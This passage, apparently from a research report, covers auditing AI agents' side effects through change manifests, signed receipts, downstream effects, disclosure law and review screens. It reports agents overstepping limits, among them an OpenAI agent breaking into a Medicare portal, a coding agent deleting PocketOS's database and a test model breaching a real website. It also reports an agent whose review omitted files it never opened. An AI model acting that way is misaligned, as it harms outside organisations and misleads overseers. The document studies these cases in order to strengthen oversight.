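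1. A program builds numbered entries from the state diff, the logs and any receipts.
2. The model writes a short explanation for each number.
3. The program attaches each explanation to its entry, discards any with an unknown number, and writes "no explanation" where one is missing.
4. If the model mentions a change that has no entry, the program puts it in a separate list of unconfirmed claims.

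The closest published design is in *Provenance Before Prose* (2026), which describes a system for generating statistical reports. A program determines the facts and prints them from a ledger, while a language model writes only short connecting passages. The paper contrasts this with a weaker hybrid in which the model chooses which values go into a template. In a manifest, that choice would again let the model leave things out.

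*REPORT-OPS* (2026), a system for reports on high-performance computing, offers indirect evidence that such controls help. A fixed program that checked the evidence raised claim-support precision from about 41% to 90%, although some other measures fell slightly.

Neither system was built for agents' side effects, and the explanations can still be false. For entry 5, the model might write that the client asked for access when no such request exists. The manifest should therefore label this text as the agent's explanation, and the text should never change the "requested" or "status" field.

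### Grouping repeated changes

When an agent reassigns 189 customer cases, as one of Khurdi's did, the manifest shouldn't show 189 lines. A program can group entries that share an action, field, permission, status and answer to "requested", then show the total and let the user open the list. The manifest should still record each case's old value, because the cases may have belonged to different people.

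A manifest should show differences that affect a decision. If 186 reassignments are confirmed and three are unknown, those three need a separate line. The line for the twelve notices should show that three went outside the company. Two identical payments should appear as two payments, even if the user authorised only one.

### Stating what nobody monitored

A short manifest can mean that the agent changed little or that the software monitored little. In one code review that Smyth and colleagues set, the agent's report listed the areas it had covered but didn't mention 25 files it had never opened. A manifest can avoid this with a coverage statement. For the client review, it might read:

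- Compared before and after: the calendar, room bookings, budget, client records and the agenda's sharing settings.
- Known only from the action log: the request to notify guests.
- Not monitored: the user's mailbox, her chat messages and any effects after 10:06.

A percentage would be less useful. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) defines coverage as a matching rate, which amounts to:

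*C* = *N*matched / *N*expected

The expected number of changes must not come only from the records being checked. If the log contains five writes and the manifest lists all five, coverage appears complete at 100%, even if the agent made a sixth write that isn't in the log.

One independent source is the list of systems the agent had permission to change, since the coverage statement can account for each of them. Another could come from Schrock's *Agent Action Control Manifest*, which uses "manifest" in a different sense. It proposes that a service declare in advance what evidence each important action must leave.

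A complete record doesn't show that a change was safe, as *Agent libOS* (2026) says of its own measure of completeness. Some questions can't be answered from a manifest, such as whether the agent sent other emails when nobody was monitoring the mailbox. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) treats "undecidable" as a proper verdict in such cases, although the method is untested.

### The privacy cost of old values

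Keeping old values in a manifest creates a second copy of sensitive data. If a user asks an agent to delete a former employee's address, a manifest containing the address partly defeats the deletion. Anyone who receives the manifest might also see budget figures or client details that they couldn't open in the original system.

IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), another proposed standard, limits this risk by recording the tool, the decision and the time without the raw content of the request. But software couldn't restore the old budget value from such a receipt. A compromise is to keep old values in separate storage, with the same access rules as the originals, and put only a reference to them in the manifest. The software can delete the values when the reversal period ends, and the entry should give that date because the undo handle stops working then.

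In a hybrid design, the explanations the model writes can also leak old values. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) examined documents that models wrote after a user had withdrawn some information. Of 1,198 documents from chat sessions, 40.1% had traces of the revision in the introductory text. A program that hides an old value should therefore also keep it from the model that writes the explanations.

### What has been tested with users

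The packet, the work receipt and the draft standards described here are proposals. mast, undo and Inkeep's panel are software, but that doesn't show whether people find unwanted changes with them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tested its design on benchmark tasks. The designs with user studies help people review an agent's work in other ways:

- Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, showed 20 people a diagram of an agent's completed steps. Their understanding and error detection improved compared with seeing only the prompt version.
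- Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, gave 14 people interactive copies of the web pages behind an agent's answer. Among correctly completed tasks, this reduced the time and perceived effort.
- *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested a tool for following an agent's spreadsheet work with 16 people. They found 2.12 issues per session, compared with 1.75 without it, but their success rates were similar (53% and 50%).

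*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an agent, comes closer to recommending a manifest. It proposes showing users any files the agent created, changed or opened beyond the task, but didn't test such a display.

A direct test could borrow its design from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which studied how 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's proposed actions. Two of its four groups saw the same facts, one in chronological order and the other organised by consequence, which isolated the effect of the arrangement. For manifests, researchers could plant unwanted changes in finished tasks and count how many of the changes people find when given a closing summary, a generated list or a hybrid.

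## Receipts that other parties can verify

Suppose the user in the client review has her agent cancel the large room at 17:50 on Thursday, ten minutes before the deadline, and the venue charges her company 180 euros anyway. The company's action log shows the cancellation, but the venue has little reason to trust a log that the company could have edited. A signed receipt, which records a single action, is better evidence because anyone can check whether it has been changed.

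### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash, like the one tau-bench uses to compare databases, is a short code calculated from data of any length. The same data always gives the same code, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash. But a hash alone doesn't protect a record, because someone who changes 180 euros to 120 in it can calculate a new hash.

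A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to calculate the signature *σ* from the receipt, and anyone with the matching public key can check it:

*σ* = Sign(private key, receipt)

Verify(public key, receipt, *σ*) = valid or invalid

Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for an altered receipt. They could still remove a whole receipt, though, and the signatures on the others would remain valid. A hash chain makes most such removals visible. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. Each receipt *r*ₙ includes a field *p*ₙ that holds the hash of the receipt before it:

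*p*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ₋₁)

Three receipts from the client review might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters:

| Receipt | Action | Hash of the previous receipt | Hash of this receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Review moved to Friday 10:00 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Room booked for 180 euros | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Client given edit access | b204 | 59fa |

If someone changes the price in receipt 2 to 120 euros, its signature no longer matches. Its hash also changes, say to e8d3, while receipt 3 still contains the old hash, b204. Someone with the private key could re-sign the altered receipt, but would also have to rewrite and re-sign receipt 3.

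Deleting receipt 3 is much easier, because receipts 1 and 2 still form a valid chain and nothing in them indicates that a third existed. Detecting the deletion requires a copy of the receipt count and the last hash (3 and 59fa), stored where the person deleting the receipt can't change it. That copy would also expose a chain that the key holder had rewritten. It protects only the receipts that existed when it was made, so a company that stores the last hash at midnight could still delete the afternoon's final receipts before then.

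### Receipts from the software that runs the agent

The software that runs the agent, often called the runtime, can issue a receipt whenever it logs a tool call. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that creates one receipt per call and then compares the agent's claims with the receipts. For the room booking, a receipt would contain:

| Field | Example | Included in the signature |
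|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code | Yes |
| Tool name | Room booking | Yes |
| Input hash | Hash of the request | Yes |
| Output hash | Hash of the booking service's reply | Yes |
| Result count | 1 | No |
| Facts | 180 euros, Friday 10:00 | No |
| Time | 10:03 | Yes |
| Duration | 150 milliseconds | No |

The published signature formula omits the result count and the facts, which are the fields NabaOS compares with the agent's claims, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. If someone altered these fields in storage, the only way to detect it would be to compare them with the saved reply, whose hash the signature does cover.

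Another limitation is that NabaOS signs receipts with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check a signature, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. The model doesn't have the key, so the receipts can protect the user from a model that invents a booking. They wouldn't help convince the venue, because the company holds the key and could have written the receipt that evening.

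Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated replies in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. NabaOS detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of invented sources, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the correct replies. The reported overall detection rate is 91%, but the rates for the six types of error average 87.2%. These figures should match because each type has the same number of cases.

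None of the six types covers omitted changes. NabaOS has a receipt for every call, so it could list any calls missing from a summary, such as the one that gave the client edit access. The benchmark doesn't test this.

### A chain kept by the operator

The company that runs an agent, its operator, can instead use public-key signatures, so outsiders can check receipts but can't forge them. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes a format for such receipts. A control program beside the agent signs each receipt, which records the action, its details, the time and whether the action succeeded. The receipt can also name the agent and the user.

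To check a chain, a verifier tests each signature, compares each stored hash with the previous receipt, and confirms that the signing key belongs to the expected operator. Without the last step, a forger could sign a chain with a different key and pass the first two checks. In Sahu's test data, changing the user's name from "alice" to "mallory" in the first receipt breaks that receipt's signature and its link to the second.

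The format requires every receipt to record success as true or false, which is awkward for a manifest. If a payment timed out, the operator would have to record "unknown" among the action's details and still choose a value for success.

Sahu also advises operators to store hashes of sensitive content instead of the content itself. The hash of an old budget value can confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but it may not keep the value secret, because someone could hash every plausible amount until one matched.

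Sahu's document is an Internet-Draft dated 16 August 2026 that expires on 17 February 2027. The Internet Engineering Task Force describes such drafts as working documents, so this is a proposal, not a standard. Sahu cites seven other drafts that propose similar records. According to Sahu, commercial macOS software already uses the format and four programs can verify it, which is some evidence that the format is practical. However, the draft reports no tests against attackers and no measurements of how many actions its receipts miss.

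*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), one of the competing drafts, first described receipts as records of what an agent "did". The later version on the IETF's site changed this to what an agent "was recorded as doing", which is all an operator's signature can support.

### Receipts from the service that received the call

If the venue's booking service had signed a receipt for the cancellation, the venue could hardly dismiss it as the company's invention. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that services do this for every call from an agent. The protocol, called Sello, works as follows:

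1. The agent presents an access token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and reply, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it and sends it to a public log.
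5. The owner finds the receipt with a code derived from the token, then checks and decrypts it.

The public log only accepts new entries, and its operator publishes a hash that depends on every entry. Independent witnesses sign this hash too, so the operator can't quietly rewrite an old entry.

Receipts like these could cover effects that the company cannot record itself. Sello lets a service add its own fields, so the calendar service could record that it sent twelve notices, which the manifest for the client review had to list as unknown.

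Figuera acknowledges that an agent that changes something without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, and that a service colluding with the operator can sign a false one. Sello's rule against replayed receipts could also hide a real duplicate. It treats two receipts as one event if they have the same service key, token, action, request, reply and timestamp to the second, so two identical charges in the same second could count as one if the service gave both the same reply.

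The tests covered only speed. On a laptop with a simulated log, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Figuera argues informally that the protocol resists a dishonest agent or operator, but the tests didn't include any attacks. He puts adoption in 2026 at zero because services have no reason to issue the receipts. A venue that expects disputes over cancellations may even prefer not to issue them.

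### Intact but incomplete

A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed exactly this record, and a valid chain shows that nobody without the key has changed, inserted or removed a receipt before the last one. Neither proves that the record was true. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever controls the key in NovaFabric, a system that seals the record of a whole run, can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

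NovaFabric also provides the clearest measurement of how much an intact record can leave out. Its checks rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried, and it recorded every expected model call and Model Context Protocol call. But it doesn't yet record some types of event, so across ten test scenarios it captured on average only 65.2% of the kinds of evidence that each scenario was supposed to produce, and the incomplete records could all still carry valid seals.

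Public logs have a similar problem. Figuera points out that a log holding twenty matching receipts could return only ten, and all ten would pass every check. An owner could download the whole log and search it herself, or have services send each receipt to several logs. Neither method would find an action that no service signed for, so a manifest builder still needs to compare receipts with a state diff.

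Receipts don't show whether an action was a good idea. A perfect receipt for the client's edit access would prove that the document service recorded the grant, but it wouldn't show whether the user had authorised it, whether sharing the agenda was wise, or what the client later did with the access.

### Tying a claim to its receipt

An agent can also attach a genuine receipt to the wrong claim. It might report that the Friday room is refundable and cite a valid receipt for a different booking. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent such swaps by hashing the claim together with its evidence. Apart from a fixed label, their formula is:

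*D* = *H*(*E* ‖ *c* ‖ *ρ* ‖ *R* ‖ *m*)

The symbol ‖ joins pieces of data. *E* is a hash of the run's log up to the answer, *c* is a hash of the claim, and *ρ* is the claim's position in the answer. *R* is a hash of the references to the supporting passages, and *m* is a hash that identifies the run and its collection of sources. Moving the claim to another run or source changes at least one of these values, so *D* no longer matches.

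The method detected 1,275 of 1,280 deliberate swaps. It caught 99.2% of the swaps that moved claims between answers. Storing citations and a log separately caught 18.0%, and giving both the same run number raised this only to 22.7%. A shared task number is therefore weak protection, so a program that attaches an agent's explanations to manifest entries should bind each explanation to its entry.

Hu and colleagues separate this check from whether the evidence supports the claim. In 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had judged, a simple test for shared words accepted 32.3% of the unsupported claims, while a stricter test that looked for contradictions accepted 7.3%. The evidence was document passages, so the results may not apply to claims about changed records. The method also assumes that the software recording the run does not falsify the record.

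### Purchases

Payments are where receipts from several parties are closest to practical use. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google developed, starts from the problem that payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has separate records for the user's authorisation, called mandates, and for the outcome:

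| Record | What it shows | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | Approval of the purchase and its terms | The user's side |
| Checkout Receipt | Whether the merchant accepted the order | The merchant |
| Payment Mandate | Permission to pay | The user's side |
| Payment Receipt | The result of the payment | The merchant's payment processor |

The Universal Commerce Protocol, when a shop uses it with AP2, requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the full checkout as the merchant signed it. If the checkout for the large room included free cancellation until 18:00, the venue couldn't later present different terms. According to the payments company Eco, the processor sends the Payment Receipt to the agent and to the provider of the user's payment credentials. A manifest builder should get the receipt from the provider because the agent could fail to pass it on, even though it can't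 alter a signed receipt.

When the user won't be present for a purchase, Eco explains, she signs open mandates in advance instead of approving a finished order. These can limit the merchants, items, budget, dates and number of payments. A mandate for one room costing up to 200 euros would have settled whether "book a bigger room" permitted spending 180 euros, but it would not show that she wanted this particular room.

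These records are not yet a settled standard. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes version 0.2 of the protocol (AP2) as a pre-release. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue on online payments* (2026) reports that AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a framework from Mastercard and Google, still have to go through the standards process of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on secure logins. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* says the framework links the user's identity and instructions with the agent's action in one record, and shows each party only the parts it needs.

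Card companies may also need a way to see these authorisations. EMVCo, which maintains technical specifications for card payments, is developing one, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). PYMNTS also expects several payment protocols to coexist (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026), so software that builds manifests will probably have to read more than one kind of receipt.

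## Consequences beyond what the agent can observe

Logs, state diffs and receipts cover only recorded systems. A change can have further effects outside those systems, including decisions people make because of it.

### One closed account in four steps

The small retailer asks its agent to close duplicate customer accounts. Two customers have the same surname and live in the same street, and the agent mistakes one of them for a duplicate of the other. She has paid for a floor lamp due for delivery the next day.

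1. **The write.** At 10:00, the agent changes the customer's status from "active" to "closed".
2. **Automatic reactions.** The shop's software has workflow rules, which are instructions it carries out whenever a certain field changes. At 10:01, one rule emails the customer that the shop has closed her account and cancelled her order. Another sends a cancellation to the delivery company.
3. **Effects at another organisation.** By 11:00, the delivery company's software has taken the lamp off the next day's round and given the slot to someone else.
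4. **What people do.** At 19:30, the customer reads the email and buys a lamp from another shop.

| Step | Visible through the agent's tools | Visible in the retailer's systems | What the user knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status changed | Yes | Yes | "14 duplicate accounts closed" |
| Email and cancellation sent | No | Yes, in the mail and workflow logs | Nothing, unless she remembers the rules |
| Lamp taken off the round | No | Only the delivery company's "accepted" reply | Nothing |
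| Lamp bought elsewhere | No | No | Nothing, unless the customer tells her |

The agent's tools show only the first step, where the call returns "status updated". The retailer's systems record events only up to the messages they sent. The user may learn of later steps before earlier ones. If the customer phones the next morning to complain, the user will hear about the purchase before she knows that the agent closed the wrong account.

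Nobody seems to have measured how often agents' changes reach the fourth step. *Task Success Is Not Enough* found unauthorised writes visible to outsiders in 7.6% of runs, but the outsiders were names in a test mailbox and couldn't react.

### Why the summary and the diff miss these effects

The simplest reason is that some consequences happen after the agent stops. A program that makes its second copy when the agent stops at 10:02 can't capture a purchase made at 19:30. It could wait until the evening, but the copy would then be full of other people's changes.

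The delivery company has the list of parcels for each van, and the other shop has the record of the sale. The retailer has no right to copy either.

Finally, most distant effects have several causes. The delivery company cancelled the lamp only because three things were true at once:

delivery cancelled = account closed ∧ rule switched on ∧ lamp not yet delivered

The cancellation would not have happened if any one of them had been false. But the rule and the undelivered lamp predated the task, so a before-and-after comparison lists only the closed account. The causes of the purchase are harder to establish. The email may have prompted it, but the other shop may have had a sale. A manifest can reasonably list the cancellation under the agent's change as a downstream effect, but it shouldn't present the purchase as something the agent caused.

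### What a manifest can still record

An entry for the closed account could contain the following by 10:02:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Customer 4471: active → closed, 10:00 |
| Known triggers | Closing email; cancellation of undelivered orders |
| Recipients | The customer; the delivery company |
| Last confirmed hand-off | Email accepted by the customer's mail provider, 10:01; cancellation accepted by the delivery company, 10:01 |
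| Check again | The parcel's status, between 11:00 and 14:00 |
| Unknown | Whether the customer has read the email, and what she has done since |

The known triggers come from the shop's own software. Before the agent writes to a field, a program can look up which rules depend on that field and list them. It can't look up the delivery company's internal rules, so the program should note in the list whose rules are covered.

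A hand-off is confirmed when the receiving system acknowledges that it has the message, but this doesn't show what happens to the message afterwards. A mail provider accepts an email before anyone reads it and may then put it in a spam folder. A signed receipt from the delivery company would be better evidence that it had cancelled the parcel, but wouldn't show how the customer reacted.

The time of the follow-up check matters because a check can be too early as well as too late. Let *t* be the time of the write, *d* the longest delay to expect in the other system, *D* the deadline for putting the mistake right and *r* the time the user needs to do it. The check should then fall in this interval:

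*t* + *d* ≤ time of check ≤ *D* − *r*

If the delivery company updates its rounds within an hour, loads the vans at 16:00 and needs two hours' notice to put a parcel back, the software should check between 11:00 and 14:00. If the company loaded the vans at 12:30 instead, the software would have to check by 10:30, but the new status might not appear until 11:00. When the new status might appear too late to put the parcel back, the software can't rely on a follow-up check and should ask the user before it closes the account.

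A separate program should make the check, because the agent will usually have stopped by then. That program needs access that outlasts the task, which is itself a risk. Its access should therefore be limited to reading the parcel's status and should expire soon after the deadline. If the delivery company doesn't answer, the status remains "unknown, last checked at 13:00".

No program can check whether the customer has bought another lamp, so a person would have to ask her. The manifest can help most by giving her name and the time of the email soon enough that she might still be undecided.

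### Twelve weeks before the first email

The retailer can at least contact its customer. In June 2026, an agent at OpenAI changed something in the systems of an organisation that did not know the agent was there.

OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them. It discovered a way into the non-public side of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its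 own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The first six dates below come from that account, and the last two from WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). All are Australian dates.

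| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness that the agent used | 88 |
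| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies know | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public | 97 |

OpenAI noticed nothing for more than half of the 83 days before the email. It found the incident while reviewing billions of earlier runs, a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. The evidence must therefore have been in OpenAI's records all along, but nobody had checked them for changes the agents had made to outside systems.

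OpenAI then knew about the matter for at least 29 days without telling the agency. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that staff had also treated it as a technical issue to raise with technical counterparts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports Kwon's testimony that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't know about it when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September.

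Waiting for the facts didn't produce the reliable account that might have justified it. According to the email of 10 September, the review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the later statement, as IT-Online gives it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The email mentioned one small test file the model had created on the server, while the statement mentions "files". Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had been doing until the briefing on 22 September. An early notice with a section for what was still unknown would have been no less accurate than the late one, and the agency could have closed the gap in August.

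OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public reports security problems, and staff did not find it until a daily sweep almost 36 hours later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the inbox also attracts hoaxes. Until somebody at the agency replied, OpenAI knew only that it had sent an email, so a notice to an affected party needs a confirmed hand-off just as much as the cancelled delivery does.

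Services Australia couldn't have been relied on to notice the breach on its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation will examine why government systems missed it. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

Finding such cases afterwards is expensive. OpenAI has said that it spends more than 500,000 US dollars a day on having its models review about 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) of data, and that it has told more than 100 organisations about incidents. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, in The Straits Times, adds that the review goes back to November 2025. A list of outside systems contacted, made at the end of each run, would have narrowed the search considerably. OpenAI would still have had to search the listed contacts, because most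 contacts with outside websites are harmless and the list wouldn't show which ones were break-ins.

OpenAI has become faster at reporting incidents, though the evidence here is the company's own account of a single case. Kwon told the inquiry that real-time monitoring had let the company alert the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours.

### People who never dealt with the agent

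In the Services Australia case, the agent had entered the affected organisation's own website. The damage spread further when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, affecting the car rental firms that use its software and the drivers who rent from them. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy, which lacked every booking made since. Until the rest of the data was recovered, a driver who had booked in that time could have arrived to collect a car and been missing from the firm's records. Such drivers had probably never heard of PocketOS, the agent or Railway, which hosted the data.

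After the deletion, neither a manifest nor a diff of the volume would have listed the drivers, because their names were in the deleted data. A program would have had to record beforehand that the volume held current bookings and which rental firms they belonged to. The firms could then have asked recent customers for their confirmation emails.

An agent can also affect people with no connection to the task. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI on a security test run by an outside company, Irregular, in which models had to break into an invented target whose name happened to match a real web address. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access but did, and a model broke into the real website, apparently believing it was part of the exercise.

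The agent would presumably have reported this as progress on the test. A manifest built from network records would have contained the real address, but an entry with the task's label, "test target," in place of the address would have hidden the problem.

### Who could tell them

Three organisations might be able to warn an affected person: the operator that runs the agent, the developer of the model, and the service that received the change. Each has only part of the information.

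The operator usually knows the most, because it has the task and the logs, and in the retailer's case the customer's email address. But it also has a motive to stay quiet, since sending a notice means admitting a mistake and may lead to a claim for compensation.

The developer can recognise a pattern across many operators only if it can see their agents' work. Reading customers' sessions to look for victims would also create a privacy problem. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was both developer and operator, so it had full access to the records. The developer of the model that PocketOS used had no obvious way to find the drivers.

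The receiving service knows whose records a change affected. But it may not notice the change, as at Services Australia, or it may see only a valid login. It also tends to know only its direct customers. Railway could identify PocketOS, PocketOS could identify the rental firms, and only the firms could identify the drivers, so a warning to the drivers would have had to pass through each of them in turn.

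Such chains can break. iTnews' *Australian authorities tire of excuses, delays on data breach disclosure* describes a 2023 case in which criminals attacked a company that provided IT services to health organisations. The company told its customers and hoped they would tell their patients, but refused to give Australia's privacy regulator its customer list. The regulator had to formally demand the list before it could make sure that the patients heard about the breach.

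### What the law requires

For most of the effects described here, no law on AI obliges anyone to tell the person affected.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that providers have 15 days to do so, or two days for the most severe incidents, and that the European Commission has received a report from OpenAI about agents that hijacked a German wiki. These reports go to the Commission's AI Office, so the people who ran the wiki might learn nothing from them. The United States has no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by AI systems, although members of Congress have introduced a bill.

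OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks, including one to consider reporting deadlines, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting them set neither a rule nor a start date. The same day, the government announced standards that would require companies building the most advanced models to report incidents promptly, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Information Age expects the legislation in 2027.

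Australia's older scheme for data breaches is stricter about timing. In 2023 the regulator said that an organisation in doubt should presume a breach had occurred without waiting for conclusive evidence, and that unauthorised access alone could be enough. It admonished one company that had asked for 10 to 12 weeks to finish its analysis, which is close to the time that passed before OpenAI's email. But the scheme protects personal information, so it probably didn't apply to the Medicare portal, which held aggregate statistics, and it wouldn't cover a wrongly cancelled lamp order either. The retailer's obligations to its customer come from the sale, whether an agent or an employee closed the account.

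### What a notice can leave out

A warning to one person can reveal information about another. If the retailer tells its customer how the mistake happened, she learns that a neighbour with the same surname also shops there. If it sends the delivery company the whole manifest, it discloses the other 13 closed accounts. The customer can decide whether to buy another lamp after reading "We closed your account by mistake at 10:00 and cancelled your delivery", and the delivery company needs only the parcel number. Software can produce such notices from single manifest entries, leaving out the user's request, other people's records and the old values.

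Fear of penalties is another reason companies stay silent. The Australian committee proposes barring regulators from penalising a company based on what it had to disclose about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they find. This would make prompt reporting less risky for the company. It would also make some penalties harder to impose, because the company's report may be the only good evidence, as it could have been in the Medicare case.

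Security is a stronger reason for delay. Publishing how the agent entered the Medicare portal would have helped attackers until the weakness was fixed. On 16 September OpenAI published its first six reports under a new framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, and the Australian breach was not among them. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial public notice as soon as possible. It was reasonable to delay publication until Services Australia had fixed the weakness, but that didn't justify delaying the private email, since the agency had to know about the weakness to fix it.

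## Showing changes to people who are not technical

The manifest for the client review has seven entries and eight columns. An administrator could work with it, but the person who asked to move the meeting is unlikely to read it between calls. She needs a shorter version in words she would use, with the full table one click away.

### The client review on one screen

Suppose she opens the screen at 10:10 on Thursday. The headline reads "Your client review is now on Friday at 10:00. The agent also made changes you didn't ask for." Below it are six entries:

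| Order | Entry | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client can now edit the agenda. You didn't ask for this. | Remove access, or keep it |
| 2 | Large room booked for 180 euros. You asked for a bigger room but didn't mention a price. Free to cancel until 18:00 today. | Cancel, or keep it |
| 3 | The agent asked the calendar to tell 12 people about the new time, 3 of them outside your company. Nobody can recall these notices. | Write a correction |
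| 4 | Room cost in the budget: 120 → 180 euros. 14 other figures changed with it. | Restore, or see the 14 figures |
| 5 | Next contact with the client: Thursday → Friday. | Restore |
| 6 | Client review: Thursday 14:00 → Friday 10:00, as you asked. | Move back (may send new notices) |

A last line reads "Not checked: your mailbox, your chat messages and anything after 10:06."

The screen orders the entries by how much the user could lose by reading each one late. The client's access to the agenda comes first, although the agent granted it last, because the client can change or copy the agenda at any moment. The user can cancel the room for free until 18:00, so that entry can wait a little at 10:10 but should move to the top at 17:30.

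Sorting by irreversibility alone would put the notices first, but she can't recall them, and the guests needed to know the new time anyway. She can restore the budget figure and the contact date at any time, and nobody outside the company sees them. The move itself comes last because she asked for it and the headline already covers it.

Access that stays open comes first, followed by changes with a deadline, changes that nobody can reverse, changes that are easy to reverse, and confirmed changes that the user requested. A program can produce this order from the manifest's fields without using a model to judge what matters.

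*The step receipt*, an undated design guide, recommends a different list, with one line for each of the agent's steps and the time it took. The guide sensibly separates what users need from what engineers need, but the time a step took is a poor measure of its importance. Giving the client access to the agenda was an important change, but it probably took less than a second.

### Documents

Suppose an agent tidies a supplier contract and makes three edits. It rewrites the introduction without changing its meaning, moves the late-payment clause to another section, and changes "The price includes delivery" to "The price excludes delivery".

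A word-level comparison would colour most of the introduction, so readers would look there first, even though it matters least. It might show the moved clause twice, as a deletion and an insertion, and it would mark only one word in the sentence about delivery.

A better list would begin with small edits to numbers, dates, names and words such as "not", "may", "must" and "excludes". A program can search for these words using a fixed list. The clause would appear as "moved from section 5 to section 2, wording unchanged", with the old and new section headings, because moving a clause can change its meaning. For example, if the rule on late payment moves under "Orders from abroad", it might no longer apply to domestic orders. If the agent changes the definition of a term, the list should also name the clauses that use it.

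Comments need their own group because an agent can delete or resolve one without touching the text. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word* describes an agent that goes through comments, edits the passage each refers to, and replies with a note on what it did. The comment, edit and reply should appear together because the reply is only the agent's account of the edit. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant can also add a short summary of unresolved edits and comments to the top of a Word document.

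Screenshots are not a reliable basis for such a list. *WordInferBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on screenshots of 280 pairs of Word documents, before and after editing, with a checklist of 81 attributes that might differ. Most of the changes the model reported were real, but it found only about a third of all the changes. It noticed bold type and fill colours but missed line spacing and shadow settings. A program that reads the document file can compare these attributes directly and put the cosmetic changes in a collapsed section.

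### Spreadsheets

If an agent edits one budget cell and fourteen others recalculate, highlighting all fifteen in the same colour doesn't show the user where to start. The screen should show the edited cell on its own, with the recalculated ones collapsed beneath it. A recalculated figure that the user knows by name, such as the total cost of the event, may deserve its own line.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* describes a spreadsheet agent called PISTA. Eight people tried an early version that highlighted every affected cell. They found the highlighting overwhelming, and several wanted to see the formula instead. PISTA therefore shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills, so a person can check one formula rather than hundreds of results.

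Some edits are hard to find in the sheet however carefully someone looks at the numbers:

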